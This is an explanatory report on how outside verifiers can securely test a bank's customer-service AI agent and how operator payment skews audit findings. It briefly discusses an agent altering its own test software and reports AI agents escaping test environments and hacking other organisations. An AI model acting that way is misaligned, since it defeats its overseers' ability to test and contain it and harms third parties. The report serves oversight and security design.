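The simplest approach is to put the whole application in the enclave, so that the measurement covers all of it: the agent's software, its instructions, the document index, the filter and a refund tool that writes to a dummy ledger. In the design for grant applications, the signed record combines hashes of the original document, the cleaned-up text given to the model, and the model with its scoring rules, and adds the time and the output. A similar record for the bank would cover the customer's question, the instructions, the retrieved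 passages and the answer. So far this is only a design. It would also leave the bank's real account system untested, so it could miss faults in how the agent connects to that system.

The hosted model is harder to move, but it may be able to stay with the supplier. Microsoft's cloud offers a service that runs language models in enclaves and publishes which versions of the model and software it has approved, and Anthropic has published its own technical approach. The bank's enclave could check the attestation of the supplier's enclave before sending each question. The supplier would keep its weights, and its staff would not see the questions. But there would be two sets of software to check, and the supplier's may contain the same kind of proprietary code that AVERI had to take on trust.

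Agents may also change the environment they are tested in. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its own test software, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. That would require continual measurement, because the usual attestation covers only the software that the enclave loaded at the start and would miss a change made an hour later. The bank's agent probably cannot rewrite its test, but a programming agent might be able to.

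Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the legal agreements and the review of code, rather than any of these technical matters. Those steps took up nearly all of the 28 minutes in 2024, even though there was nothing to protect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds a gap between the secure testing arrangements that are possible and those anyone has put in place. The owner can also decline. Beers and Toner point out that the model's owner could approve or refuse every question in OpenMined's projects, and they want legislation to back important research that owners would rather avoid.

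The parties need to do some of the review only once. If a verifier uses the same test program for 20 banks, the program's measured hash is the same each time. The second bank's engineers can compare it with the hash the first bank approved and read only the parts that differ. Each bank's own instructions and documents can go in as data after the program has started, with separate hashes, so that a new tariff doesn't require the parties to review the program again.

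## Security risks created by the verifier's access

A verifier that connects to the bank gives attackers another way in. Its software runs inside the bank's network, sometimes with broad permissions, and an update can change what it does. The verifier's own systems may store exported traces and the keys to the bank's agent or the supplier's model. If the verifier works for 30 banks, an attacker who breaks into it once may reach all 30.

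Tlaie and Farrell rank threats to remote evaluations of developers' models by how capable and determined an attacker has to be. State espionage requires the most of both. Exploiting an access key that someone accidentally posted in public requires the least, because anyone who finds the key can use it. In other examples, attackers trick evaluators into revealing their logins, an evaluator carelessly saves credentials in an unsecured store, or a badly configured test environment exposes one project's data to another. All of these could happen just as easily to a firm that tests a bank's agent.

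Exported data is at risk even if no key leaks, because a thief can take it from the verifier. OpenAI had to warn users about a breach at Mixpanel, an outside company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website. Traces are more sensitive than website statistics because they contain customers' messages and may also contain passwords or access keys that the agent's tools used.

### Break-ins through trusted tools

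The closest documented cases involve a sales chatbot, a security scanner and a platform for evaluating AI. Each had the kind of access a verifier might ask for.

The chatbot was Drift, from Salesloft. To connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, businesses gave it a token, which lets one program access another without a password. Attackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025. They also got into Drift's cloud account and stole customers' tokens there, according to The Record.

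From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves exported large amounts of data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems, according to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Trend Micro estimates that the attack hit more than 700 organisations.

Restricting which network addresses could connect would have limited the damage. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried to access the company's Salesforce records with a stolen Drift token and failed. Okta, which sells login systems, had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved addresses.

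The scanner was Trivy, a free program that looks for known security faults in software. Companies often run it automatically when they build a program, on machines that also hold keys to their cloud accounts. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, describes the attack. Attackers stole a privileged token in late February 2026. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on one Trivy component to malicious code. Customers who asked for a version they already used got the attackers' code, which stole their keys and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal.

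The European Commission received a compromised copy of Trivy through its normal software updates. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, says the attackers obtained a cloud key with management rights over other Commission accounts. They took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from websites hosted for up to 71 clients, 42 of them inside the Commission. The first alerts came five days after the attackers stole the key. A key with only the rights the job needed would have been much less useful to them, and CERT-EU advises organisations to restrict keys this way.

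Attackers can use keys stolen from one company to break into another. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* links the poisoned scanner to a compromise of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many companies' AI models. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and others (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*).

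Braintrust, an evaluation platform, is the example most similar to a verifier. In May 2026 it discovered that attackers had entered one of its cloud accounts, which probably gave them the keys that customers use to call AI models. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the attack affected at least one customer and that three others saw suspicious jumps in their use of models. Braintrust advised all its customers to replace the keys they had used with it. A separate key for testing, with a low spending limit, would have reduced the possible loss.

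*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were still harvesting AI access keys in November 2026, partly to use models at other people's expense. If the bank's test and its live agent share a key, a thief could use up the bank's allowance with the supplier and leave the agent unable to answer customers.

### Limiting what a stolen key can do

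Putting an expiry date on the verifier's access is one of the easiest defences. The known thefts from Drift's customers took place over 11 days. If a similar attack came at a random time of year, a key that existed for only three weeks would have about an 8% chance of being valid on at least one day of the attack ((21 + 10) ÷ 365 ≈ 0.085), while a permanent key would be valid throughout. The drawback for the verifier is that somebody has to approve new accounts whenever a test overruns or the bank wants a retest.

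Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its job requires. A read-only role lets the verifier's staff read traces but not edit the agent, its documents or its settings. This makes faults slower to investigate. If a tester suspects that an old tariff caused a wrong answer, the quickest check is to remove the document and repeat the question, but a tester with a read-only role has to ask a bank engineer to remove it. Narrow rights can also hide faults in parts of the system that the verifier is not allowed to open.

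Charnock and colleagues recommend least privilege for outside evaluators of developers' models. They also recommend separation of duties, which divides sensitive tasks so that no one person controls them all. They admit that these safeguards take staff time, and that even leading AI companies may lack available staff with the right experience. One of their remedies is to have a single employee coordinate the evaluation, which would work just as well at a bank.

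The bank can also limit where the verifier's staff can log in from, as Okta did with its employees. The staff would have to connect through a fixed network address, which is inconvenient when they travel. Okta had to move all its employees onto a private network to make its restrictions work, and it says many online services don't offer such restrictions. Another option is to tie a token cryptographically to one program, so that a stolen copy doesn't work on the thief's machine.

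With allow-listed egress, where only approved connections may leave the network, the verifier can't use a hosted judge model or receive automatic error reports unless the bank approves those connections. The list also has to be narrow. The malicious Trivy code first tried to send stolen keys to a web address that looked like Aqua's. If that failed, it tried to create a public page on the victim's own GitHub account and upload the keys there. A company that blocked unknown addresses but allowed GitHub could still have lost its keys.

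Tlaie and Farrell also suggest limiting the speed of the verifier's connection. At one megabit per second, 92 gigabytes would take about eight and a half days to transfer out, while a one-megabyte results file would take eight seconds. But this limit would not slow a thief who connects from elsewhere with a stolen key, as the attackers did at the Commission.

### Controlling updates

The Trivy attackers pointed existing version labels at different code, so the bank should identify the verifier's software by its hash and also check the maker's digital signature. According to Aqua Security, the forged code changes lacked the signatures that the originals carried. However, signatures are less useful against someone who controls the maker's release system, and the attackers also used Trivy's own release automation to publish a malicious version of the main program.

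Waiting to install updates can protect a customer from a malicious release. Aqua's paid product takes in new Trivy code late and only after a security review, so it never included the malicious version. The Trivy team detected the main attack about three hours after it began, so a customer who waited a week before installing any update would have avoided it. But some updates fix security holes that attackers already know about, and a customer who waits remains exposed to those.

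For a three-week test, the bank and the verifier can freeze the verifier's software, which also keeps the scoring the same throughout. If a serious fault appears, the verifier sends a fix, the bank reviews the changes, and the verifier reruns any tests whose results the fault could have affected. The verifier loses time, and it has to maintain several versions if its clients freeze different ones.

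### Logs and removal

The operator should keep the record of what the verifier's accounts do, because an intruder who takes over the verifier's systems could erase records kept there. The Drift attackers deleted the jobs they had used to extract data, but Larsen and colleagues say this did not affect the logs, so victims could still look for signs of theft.

A full recording of each session would show the bank how the verifier scores answers. A less revealing log would record the account, the time, the command and the amount of data, with a hash in place of any confidential text. The verifier would reveal that text only if something went wrong.

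Access often remains active after it is no longer needed. The security company Zscaler told CyberScoop that it was about to retire its Drift token when the Drift attack came, but had left it active until the end of August. SpyCloud was no longer a Salesloft customer, but the attackers still got in, apparently because nobody had deactivated its token. An old, unrevoked LiteLLM master key led to another malicious release, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

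To prove that it has removed the verifier's access, the bank can keep a list of every account, token and key from the first day and cancel them all at the end. It then tries to log in with each one and records the refusals. The list has to be complete, as Aqua showed when it failed to replace all of its credentials.

Nobody can prove in the same way that the verifier has deleted its copies of the bank's data, so the bank has to trust a signed statement. That is a good reason to export little. Zscaler said that Salesloft had passed its security questionnaire, so a supplier's written assurances are weak evidence. The verifier may also need the deleted evidence if somebody disputes its report. One solution is for the bank to store the evidence while the verifier keeps a hash of it.

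### When the operator approves everything

The bank would be safest if it had to approve each of the verifier's queries and updates in advance. But its staff could then prepare the agent for the queries, refuse awkward ones on security grounds, and delay an update that made the scoring stricter.

Suppose the verifier has 1,000 questions, and the agent would get 50 of them wrong. The bank refuses 50 questions, including 30 that the agent would have gotten wrong. The verifier then counts 20 errors in 950 answers, or 2.1%, when the true rate is 5%.

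The verifier can limit the harm by publishing the number of refusals. The error rate would be 2% (20 ÷ 1,000) if the agent had passed all 50 refused questions, and 7% (70 ÷ 1,000) if it had failed them all. The report should give this range. Each refusal widens it, which gives the bank a reason to refuse fewer questions.

It is better for the bank to approve limits on the test than to approve each question. It might allow up to 1,000 conversations an hour with the staging agent, using only invented customers and no live tools. Software enforces those limits without anyone reading the questions in advance. A member of the bank's security staff who is not involved in running the agent can stop the test in an emergency, and the verifier reports each stop and the reason given for it.

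Updates are harder to approve this way, because a reviewer has to read the code to judge whether it is safe. The bank and the verifier could hire an outside reviewer who tells the bank whether the code is safe but not how it scores answers. If that costs too much for a small test, the bank's security staff could do the review themselves, under an agreement not to discuss the scoring with the team that runs the agent.

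### Damage caused by tests

An honest verifier can also do harm. Part of its job is to try to get the agent to break the rules, and if the agent has real tools, each successful attempt will actually issue a refund, send an email or change somebody's account. If 500 of 5,000 test conversations each ended in a wrong £20 refund, the bank would pay out £10,000 and have 500 false entries in its records, which might set off fraud alerts.

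An agent may also reach systems outside the test. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), AI developers disclosed that year that agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic attributed its cases partly to a misunderstanding with its outside evaluator about internet access. Before the run, a bank engineer should therefore try to reach an outside address from the test environment and confirm that the connection fails.

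The verifier can test the agent's tools in three ways. A simulated tool accepts the agent's request and returns an invented reply, but does nothing else. A staging environment runs the bank's real tool software on invented accounts. A limited production test uses the live system, with few conversations and strict caps.

| Method | What can go wrong | What it can miss | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
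| Simulated tools | Little, if no real tool is connected | Faults in the real tools, and unusual error messages | Attacks and large runs |
| Staging | A copied setting connects a tool to a live service | Differences between staging and production | Refund limits and access rights |
| Limited production | Real payments, messages and changes to records | Rare failures, because the test is small | Checking that production behaves like staging |

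Simulated tools are the safest, but they may leave out errors that real systems produce. For example, a real account system sometimes times out after it has paid a refund, and the agent may then request the same refund again. A simulation can reveal this fault only if somebody thought to include that kind of timeout.

Staging uses the real software, so it is more likely to reveal such faults, but it can also do harm. If the bank copies staging from production, it may contain customers' email addresses and a working connection to the mail server. The system could then respond to the first test complaint by emailing an apology to a real customer. The bank should replace the addresses and disconnect staging from the mail server before the verifier starts.

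For a production test, the bank could let the verifier hold 50 conversations through accounts that belong to consenting bank staff. The payment system should cap refunds at £1 for those accounts, because the agent may refund more than that even if the verifier asks for less. An engineer should watch the test, stop it if necessary, and reverse the entries afterwards. Fifty conversations without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 6%, so the verifier should measure the failure rate in staging and use the production test to check whether the agent behaves differently there.

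### The bank's permissions

For a three-week test in the bank's VPC, the permissions might look like this:

| Permission | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Send questions to the staging agent | Granted for the test | At most 1,000 conversations an hour, from the verifier's fixed address |
| Read staging traces and settings | Granted for the test | Read-only |
| Send results out of the network | Granted for the test | Agreed fields only |
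| Install the verifier's software | Limited to one day | A bank engineer holds the role and then deletes it |
| Read real conversations | Limited to two days | On screen, after redaction |
| Test the live agent | Limited to one afternoon | 50 conversations, staff accounts, £1 cap on refunds |
| Hold the key to the supplier's model | Refused | The staging agent uses its own key, with a spending limit |
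| Edit the agent's instructions, documents or filters | Refused | A bank engineer makes changes on request and logs them |
| Update the software during the run | Refused | Exception for a serious fault, after review |
| Open production databases | Refused | None |

The verifier should include this table in its report, along with any requests the bank refused. An insurer could then see, for example, that the verifier never looked inside the production databases and that its only evidence about the live refund tool comes from 50 conversations.

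## How payment by the operator affects the findings

The bank that sets the verifier's permissions also pays the verifier. A verifier that wants to keep the bank as a client may look less hard for faults or describe them more gently. The bank can also shape the findings even if the verifier is honest.

### Six routes of influence

| Route | Example at the bank | What a relying party can ask for |
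|---|---|---|
| Choice of verifier | The bank hires the firm with a name for easy passes | How the bank chose, and which firms it turned down |
| Scope | The test covers fees and opening hours but not refund disputes | The list of exclusions, and who proposed each one |
| Access | The bank withholds traces, so the verifier can't explain the wrong answers it finds | The requests that the bank refused |
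| Renewal | The verifier hopes to test the agent again next year | The share of the verifier's income that comes from the bank |
| Advice | The verifier helps redesign the agent, then tests its own work | All other business between the two |
| Publication | The bank shows its insurer a favourable summary | The full report, and a list of every test the bank commissioned |

Contract renewal and advisory work influence the verifier's judgement. The operator's control over the choice of verifier, scope, access and publication can mislead a relying party even if every verifier is honest. Suppose the agent fails in 1% of conversations, and the bank hires four honest firms that each test 300 random conversations. There is about a 59% chance that at least one firm sees no more than one failure. The bank can show its insurer that firm's report, with a failure rate of 0.33% or less, and withhold the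 other three. If verifiers announced each engagement before it began, outsiders would notice when no report followed.

A narrow scope is harder to notice, because everything in the report may be true.

### When honesty pays

Let L be the business a verifier expects to lose by reporting a fault, p the chance that someone discovers the fault if the verifier hides it, and F the penalty that follows. On money alone, honesty pays if:

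p × F > L, so F > L ÷ p

If an adverse report puts $200,000 of renewals at risk and the chance of detection is 2%, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to deter misreporting. At 20%, it has to exceed $1 million. Few testing firms could pay $10 million, so raising the chance of detection is usually more realistic than raising the penalty.

A verifier can gain by hiding a client's fault if detection is unlikely, even if its reputation is worth more than any one client, as is commonly argued. Suppose a firm has 30 clients, each worth $200,000, and would lose them all if it were caught hiding a fault. At a 2% chance of detection, hiding one fault costs the firm $120,000 on average, less than the $200,000 it saves by keeping the client. At 20%, the average cost is $1.2 million. The expected loss exceeds the gain only if the chance of detection is above about 3.3%.

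The model assumes that the verifier lies deliberately, but a verifier can also favor the bank when scoring doubtful answers. If 1,000 answers include 40 clear errors and 20 doubtful ones, a verifier that counts none of the doubtful answers as errors reports an error rate of 4%, and one that counts them all reports 6%. Neither has lied, and a later reviewer would struggle to show that either did anything wrong.

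### Pollution audits and credit ratings

The strongest evidence that payment arrangements change findings comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions on three visits a year and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared 473 plants that they had assigned at random to two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they changed four things over two years:

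1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
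|---|---|---|
| Typical fee | About $480 | About $900 |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the existing system, the price of an audit was often lower than the cost of the measurements it required, so some auditors probably never took them. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest firms.

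Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise that step.

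Credit ratings provide weaker evidence of the same problem. Companies that issue bonds commonly pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A fixed difference in method would not easily explain that pattern, though the study did not assign companies at random. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its ratings team, which was more commercially oriented. An AI verifier could similarly separate the people who score answers from those who sell the next contract.

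The direction of the bias probably carries over to AI, but the size of the effects may not. A pollutant has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a repeat reading can show that an auditor was wrong. The bank's verifier chooses its own questions and scoring rules, so two honest verifiers may disagree, which leaves more room for leniency. But the bank can freeze a staging copy of its agent, which a factory cannot do with its emissions, so a second verifier can test exactly the same system.

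Gujarat's regulator also received every report and could have a plant's electricity cut off. If only the bank sees the verifier's report, a more truthful report may have much less effect than it did in Gujarat.

Anyone who sees many certificates can use one of the trial's checks, which is to look for scores clustered just above the pass mark. If a standard requires a score of 95% and most certified agents score between 95% and 96%, either the operators stop improving their agents once they pass or the verifiers help them pass. Repeating the tests would show which explanation is right.

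### A paid audit of hiring software

The pymetrics audit is one of the few AI cases with a public contract. pymetrics makes software that screens job applicants by how they play online games. In 2020 it paid Northeastern University to check whether it built its models to satisfy the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on discrimination in hiring. Under the rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most selected group. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

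Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* set a price of $104,465, payable in three instalments. The money went to the university as a grant, not to the auditors personally, and Wilson and colleagues say that all of it arrived before they delivered their findings. Northeastern University's audit report calls the payments "up-front", although the last was due after the project ended. The team considered working unpaid, but worried that this would exclude auditors without other funding and exploit graduate students.

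In return, the team got the source code, internal manuals, a day with the staff and eight notebooks, the working files in which pymetrics builds its models. The team worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided and kept its test methods secret from the company. pymetrics drew five of the notebooks at random from recent projects, so the auditors had to trust that the selection was random. The lead auditor also promised not to take a job with a competitor, according to Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits*.

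The publication terms are a good model for the bank's contract. pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft for trade secrets and patentable inventions. It could start fixing problems and have the report mention the fixes, but it could not edit or block the findings. If it shared the final report, it had to share the full text.

The liability terms are a worse model, because they capped the university's liability to pymetrics at the fee. If a commercial verifier would lose $200,000 in renewals by reporting a fault, and could be penalized no more than its fee of about $100,000 for hiding it, hiding the fault would be profitable even if discovery were certain.

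pymetrics passed. Its code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and the auditors could not get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated data. The software would have let an employee release an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second person.

Critics objected mainly to the scope. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, argue that audits of this kind often cover a narrow range of concerns that the developer has set in advance. Wilson and colleagues had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combinations such as Asian women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or the company's yearly checks on models already in use. They defend the narrow scope by arguing that an audit needs clear criteria and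 that US regulators had set these. They also published the exclusions so readers could judge for themselves.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a later study, shows how much those exclusions mattered. It analysed about 4.2 million real applications that pymetrics' models had scored. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the rule. When positions were analysed separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

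The 2021 audit examined how pymetrics tested models before release, on a reference group rather than the people who later applied, so it could be entirely correct and still miss this. There is no evidence that the fee caused the narrow scope. The bank's verifier could make the same mistake by reporting one error rate for all customers when the agent does much worse with some of them, such as the recently bereaved.

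Publication can distort the findings further. The auditing firm BABL AI examined the same product in 2023 (*Summary of Bias Audit Results*, 2023) and again two years later for Harver, which now owns pymetrics (*Summary of Bias Audit Results*, 2025). Harver's introduction to the 2025 summary reports compliance with New York City's audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". Compliance cannot ensure that, because the audits can miss disparities. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the 2026 researchers found the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to pool positions and employers, and pooling hid the disparities.

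### A certifier that also sells insurance

One company holds more of these roles under AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that requires quarterly tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Separate accredited auditors collect evidence and write the reports. Zack Korman, a critic of the scheme, argues that the arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

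AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, reply that the insurance gives them a reason to audit carefully, because AIUC has to pay if it certifies a bad agent and the agent causes losses. In its launch statement, which Insurance Journal (2025) carried, the company said that the price and availability of cover depend directly on audit results.

This is a better safeguard than reputation alone because the certifier is penalised without anyone having to prove it was careless. Its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing to other insurers. The safeguard also works only for harm that leads to a claim. If the bank's agent overcharges 10,000 customers by £2 each, most will never notice, and the insurer may pay nothing.

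Insurers can also make money from risky clients. Suppose an agent is likely to cause $80,000 of claims a year and the operator will pay an annual premium of $120,000. The insurer gains $40,000 a year on average by certifying and covering it. The premium reflects the risk, but a relying party sees only the certificate. AIUC could answer much of this criticism by publishing how many applicants fail and how much it pays out on certified agents.

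Some of the writing in favour of AI insurance comes from people with an interest in it. Trout, who wrote *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), is now a research fellow at AIUC, but finished the underlying research before joining and without AIUC funding.

### Evaluators inside AI developers

In 2026 the argument about independence shifted to the companies that develop the strongest models, several of which called for outside evaluators to work inside their organisations. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded in September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

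The signatories don't object to payment by the developer, as long as it doesn't depend on the findings and the developer doesn't own or control the evaluator or have other significant business with it. They want evaluators to have the access of highly privileged employees and be able to speak directly to the company's board. They also want evaluators to be free to publish after a time-limited process that removes only sensitive material, such as trade secrets and customers' data. They also ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unwelcome report. Continued funding deals with the renewal problem more directly than a ban on contingent fees does, but the letter doesn't specify who would provide it.

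Many signatories lead organisations that carry out evaluations, and one is AIUC's Dattani, so some would benefit from the demand they are trying to create. Most of the conditions would still make an evaluator's work harder to influence, whoever got the contract.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation of its models will create meaningful oversight. Whether any such scheme does so depends largely on who picks the evaluators, who can end their access and who decides what they may publish. Even if a charity pays their salaries, evaluators who work inside a company depend on it for information and continued access, and they get to know its staff. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

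Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects instead that developers rarely make standardised claims that anyone could verify about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. Even a completely independent evaluator would therefore have to rely on judgement. The bank's verifier relies less on judgement, because anyone with the records can check whether the agent refunded more than £50 without approval.

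The bank's contract could include most of the letter's conditions unchanged, but not access equal to a senior employee's, which would conflict with the narrow permissions that protect the bank's customers.

### The case for operator payment

The operator has the most immediate reason to pay for verification. PwC spent 520 hours testing UOB's chatbot, and few regulators or charities could pay for that much testing at every bank. An operator that has commissioned a test is also more likely to lend engineers, open its code and fix the problems the verifier finds. Wilson and colleagues could not have examined pymetrics' source code without the company's consent.

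An operator that doesn't pay for a study still controls whether it can happen. Bommasani and colleagues got their data under an agreement that gave pymetrics no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. But their access ended in December 2025, and Lichtenberg reports that they worry the results may discourage other companies from sharing data.

Payment by the operator is easiest to defend when the bank wants the findings for itself, for instance to catch faults before launch, because a lenient report would waste its money. The incentives are much worse when the bank wants a report to show an insurer or regulator, because the bank then benefits from a clean result even if that result is false.

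### Other ways to pay and check

| Arrangement | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient verifier, and most of the pressure to win renewal | Scope, access and publication |
| Flat fees from a pool | Payment that depends on the result, and fees too low to cover the work | Shopping, if the operator still chooses |
| Payment by an insurer | The payer's wish for a clean result | Harm that the policy does not cover, and a possible motive to overstate risk |
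| Payment by other relying parties | Dependence on the operator's money | Each party's hope that another will pay, and the operator's control of access |
| Refusal of fees | Dependence on any client's money | Dependence on donors and on the operator's consent |
| Repeat checks by a second verifier | A low chance of detection | Blind spots that both verifiers share |
| Rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | Shopping for the next verifier, and lost knowledge of the system |

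Rotation looks weak on its own. Under Gujarat's existing rules, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. (Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.)

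Random assignment is more promising, though the bank would have to give network access to a firm it had not chosen. An industry body could keep a panel of, say, ten firms that had passed security checks and draw one by lot for each test. Some of them would know little about banking, so the panel would need separate lists for different kinds of system. The fee also has to cover the cost of the work, or the assigned firm will test less thoroughly. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the central fund themselves, so their trial doesn't show whether operators would pay into one voluntarily.

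Relying parties may not pay for a report even when its total value to them exceeds its cost. If a report costs $100,000 and is worth $5,000 to each of 40 insurers and corporate customers, it is worth $200,000 in total, but none of them would buy it alone. A levy would solve this if somebody had the power to collect it. Verifiers can also refuse fees altogether, but only if they have other income.

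Repeat checks directly raise the chance of detecting a false report. Suppose the first verifier reports an error rate of 1%, and a second asks the same frozen agent 300 new questions and calls for an investigation if it finds seven or more errors. The second verifier will call for one about 99% of the time if the true rate is 5%, but only about 17% of the time if it is 1.5%. It will also wrongly challenge an accurate 1% report about 3% of the time. Repeat checks will therefore usually catch a verifier that greatly understates the error rate, but usually miss one that shades it slightly in the operator's favour. They also miss anything outside a scope that both verifiers accept, so a second team with the same instructions would probably have passed pymetrics too.

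Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform support one another. A higher fee without checks can become payment for silence, and checks are less effective if plants can still choose auditors known for leniency. A workable combination for the bank would be a verifier drawn from a panel, a flat fee held by a third party until the report arrives, and a ban on the verifier selling advice for a year before and after the engagement. After the first report is final, the panel would pick one engagement in five for a repeat test. If each test costs $100,000, the repeats add an average of $20,000 per engagement. The second verifier should also have a day or two to test something it chooses from outside the agreed scope.

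## What laws, standards and contracts require

Few laws require an outside check of a customer-service agent, so the bank would have to put most of its safeguards into contracts. The laws that require outside verifiers mainly cover hiring software, very large online platforms, certain high-risk AI systems and the developers of the strongest models. The bank must still follow rules on suppliers, personal data and security breaches, which depend on where it does business.

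### European rules for companies that use AI

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, which put an AI system on the market or into use under their own name, from deployers, which use one. A bank that builds its own agent around a hosted model is probably both. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that explains and refunds fees is probably not high-risk, but could become so if the bank let it assess who can afford an overdraft.

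Even then, the bank would not need an outside verifier. For most high-risk uses, including assessing creditworthiness, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements. Member states authorise outside organisations, called notified bodies, to assess products. These bodies deal mainly with some biometric systems and with AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

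Annex VII of the Act gives a notified body access in stages. The body starts with the technical documents. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. It can ask the provider for more tests or run its own. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request.

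This order protects trade secrets and works well for faults that leave signs in documents or test results, but badly for backdoors, because a notified body that has found nothing suspicious will struggle to justify requesting the model.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A bank planning around the later dates would need to confirm them in the amended regulation, because a proposal does not change the law.

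The Digital Services Act (DSA) has stricter audit rules, but only for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, they must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They may not obstruct or unduly influence the auditor, and the auditor must explain anything it could not examine. But they choose the auditor themselves, so they can look for a lenient one.

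For the bank, the most useful European law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, its contract must give the financial firm unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The firm can appoint a third party to exercise these rights. The bank would have a strong case that the function is important if it had closed its call centre and relied on the agent, but not if the agent only answered a few questions about opening hours.

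DORA's "unrestricted" right of access may not entitle the bank's verifier to the model's weights, because the regulation concerns the security and continuity of services. The parties may also agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers. A supplier that serves thousands of customers from shared machines will probably offer a certificate or an existing audit report instead.

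| | AI Act, notified bodies | DSA, Article 37 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers of some high-risk systems | Very large platforms and search engines | Financial firms, through supplier contracts |
| What the verifier may see | Documents and data, then the model as a last resort | All relevant data and premises | The supplier's premises and relevant documents, for important functions |
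| What it must keep secret | What it learns in its work, except from the authorities | What it learns, even after the audit ends | Set mainly by the contract |
| How independent it must be | No stake in the system, no ties to the provider or its competitors, no consultancy | No related non-audit services for 12 months before and after, no fee that depends on the result, at most 10 years in a row | The firm may use its own auditors or outside ones, with suitable skills |

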